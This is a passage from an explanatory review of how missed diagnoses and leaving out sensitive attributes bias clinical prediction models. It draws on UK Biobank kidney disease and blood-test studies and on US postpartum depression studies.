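| Women | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
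| Men | 1.51 | 1.36 | 1.02 |

Leaving out the sensitive attributes made the underprediction worse for non-White patients, deprived patients and women. In the naive model, being non-White raised the odds of a diagnosis by 24%. Without that term, non-White patients' predicted risks fell by about a fifth. For a non-White patient whose risk would be 7% at the reference testing rate, the naive model would predict about 5.4% and the blind model about 4.3%, so only the naive model would flag the patient at a 5% threshold.

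The AUROC barely changed because age largely determines how people are ranked, as it does in cardiovascular scores. In the naive model, being non-White had the same effect as being two and a half years older, and only 5.6% of participants were non-White. The imputed model raised most people's predicted risks by a similar proportion, which left their order almost unchanged.

The naive and imputed models differed most in the weight of diabetes. Diabetes doubled the odds of kidney disease in the naive model but raised them by only 48% in the imputed model. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months, so part of the apparent effect of diabetes came from doctors looking for kidney disease in these patients.

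### How much do the kidney results prove?

The imputed model's near-perfect calibration is weak evidence, because the researchers scored all three models against outcomes that the same hidden Markov model had filled in. A logistic regression with a term for a group predicts as many events in that group as there are in the data used to fit it. The imputed model was therefore almost certain to have O:E ratios near 1, whether or not the filled-in diagnoses were right. The researchers corrected for overfitting by repeated resampling, but they reran the hidden Markov model each time, so this was not an independent check.

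For the same reason, the naive model's overall ratio of 1.51 mostly reflects how many diagnoses the method added, roughly 1,800 on top of the 3,524 recorded. If the method added too many, the naive model was better than it appears.

The harm from leaving out ethnicity is more certain, because it does not depend on the filled-in outcomes. Dividing the blind model's ratio for non-White patients by the naive model's gives 1.61 / 1.30 = 1.24, which is approximately the ratio the blind model would have against recorded diagnoses alone. The equivalent figure for the most deprived fifth is 1.14. The non-White figure is imprecise, because the 6,899 non-White participants probably had only about 200 recorded diagnoses.

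In this study, non-White participants had 1.49 times the odds of being tested compared with similar White participants, so it is not an example of doctors neglecting ethnic minorities. People in the most deprived fifth had 1.11 times the odds of everyone else. Among the sensitive attributes, only being female was associated with less testing (odds ratio 0.69). Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tested non-White and deprived patients because of other illnesses that the model did not include.

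The method treated a normal urine result as proof that a patient did not have kidney disease, but doctors can also diagnose the disease from a blood test of kidney function alone. The kidney data may therefore be closer to the simulation in which tests missed some cases than to the one in which every assumption held.

The paper is inconsistent about the reference group. The text describes it as White men outside the most deprived fifth who have diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, but Equation 13 sets all three conditions to absent. For a 57-year-old, the published coefficients give a testing rate of about 33% every six months under the text's definition and 1.4% under the equation's. The results fit the text's definition, because the cohort's average was 2.5% and the equation's lower rate could hardly have raised the number of diagnoses by half.

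If the text is right, the imputed model predicts how many people would have a diagnosis if doctors monitored everyone as closely as they monitor men with three serious conditions. Most of the correction for non-White patients then comes from the higher testing rate for those conditions. Giving non-White patients the White testing rate would alone have reduced their diagnoses.

### Comparing diagnoses with blood tests

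A second UK Biobank study supports the pattern of testing without relying on a hidden Markov model. UK Biobank took blood from participants when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, which covered 186,449 participants, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used the results to find people with signs of disease and checked whether their records already showed it. The table gives the share of people with abnormal results who had a record of the condition.

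| Blood result in the range for | Non-White and White | Most and least deprived fifth | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 78% and 82% | 81% and 80% | 81% and 82% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 79% and 67% | 69% and 66% | 64% and 72% |
| Anaemia | 57% and 36% | 45% and 34% | 40% and 34% |

For kidney disease, all three differences are in the same direction as the differences in testing rates that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated. However, the ethnic comparison includes only 102 non-White people, and the difference by deprivation is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both studies also used the same volunteers, who are healthier and less deprived than the general population.

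The table also shows that the direction of the bias depends on the disease. Anaemia was missing from the records much more often in White participants, and its severity did not explain why doctors were slower to recognise it in them. Diabetes was missing slightly more often in non-White participants. However, a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and some of these people would have had a normal result on another day.

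Jeong and colleagues also compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on blood results. They used each model to choose which 10% of people without a diagnosis should have a test. For diabetes, they found 32% of the non-White participants with undiagnosed high blood sugar using the model trained on recorded diagnoses, and 89% using the model trained on blood results. The share found among White participants did not change.

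That improvement required a lot of testing. The model trained on blood results selected 74% of undiagnosed non-White participants for testing, compared with 26% for the other model. Only about 3% of those selected had blood sugar in the diabetes range. The better outcome data does not fully explain the extra cases, because the researchers also trained this model only on people without a diagnosis.

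For anaemia, scoring the models against later diagnoses would have led to choosing the wrong model. The model trained to predict diagnoses over the next five years was better at predicting those diagnoses than the model trained on blood results (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.63), but worse at finding people who were anaemic at enrolment (0.63 versus 0.71).

### Postpartum depression

In one study of depression after childbirth, leaving out race had the opposite effect. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used records of 573,634 American women with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. White women had about twice Black women's odds of a recorded diagnosis, after adjustment for other risk factors.

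The researchers measured fairness as the ratio between the two groups' rates of predicted depression, where 1 means equal rates. For logistic regression, the ratio was 0.31 with race in the model and 0.61 without it. Reweighting the training data to remove the association between race and diagnosis raised the ratio to 0.79.

As with similar measures, a ratio of 1 is fair only if the groups' true risks are equal, and diagnoses cannot show whether they are. Screening everyone gives better evidence. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) used data from a Los Angeles hospital that gives all patients a depression questionnaire after a live birth. Among 19,430 patients, the odds of a positive result on one questionnaire were 1.47 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic White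 patients, and 1.38 times as high on another.

If the same is true of the women on Medicaid, Black women there have more depression but fewer diagnoses, so race meets the condition in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule. But the two populations differ, and a questionnaire is also an imperfect measure. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis.

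Models trained on the questionnaire results predicted depression more often in minority patients and missed fewer of their cases. The models ranked patients poorly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.64. Reweighting almost removed the difference in predictions between groups, which hid a difference that screening had found in this hospital.

### Missed diagnoses and missing ethnicity

Missed diagnoses and missing ethnicity data can occur in the same patients. Among the UK Biobank participants with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 99% of those whose GP had tested it in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of the rest. People who seldom see a doctor are therefore more likely to lack both a diagnosis and a recorded ethnicity. A complete-case model leaves many of them out. This error may happen to offset the missed diagnoses, bringing the model's predictions closer to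 the true risk of disease than the recorded rate in the whole population is.

Multiple imputation of ethnicity cannot correct for missed diagnoses, because it uses the recorded outcome. Even if it worked perfectly, it would recover only each group's risk of being diagnosed, rather than of having the condition.

Developers can sometimes choose an outcome that doctors are less likely to miss. A heart attack that brings someone to hospital is harder to overlook than early kidney disease, which has no symptoms. They can also test a random sample of patients. Jeong and colleagues used blood results from a tenth of their training participants, either to train a model directly or to correct one trained on recorded diagnoses. The two approaches did equally well for diabetes and kidney disease, but direct training did better for anaemia. The hidden Markov model needs no extra testing, but it works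 only for diseases that get steadily worse and whose stage doctors record at diagnosis.
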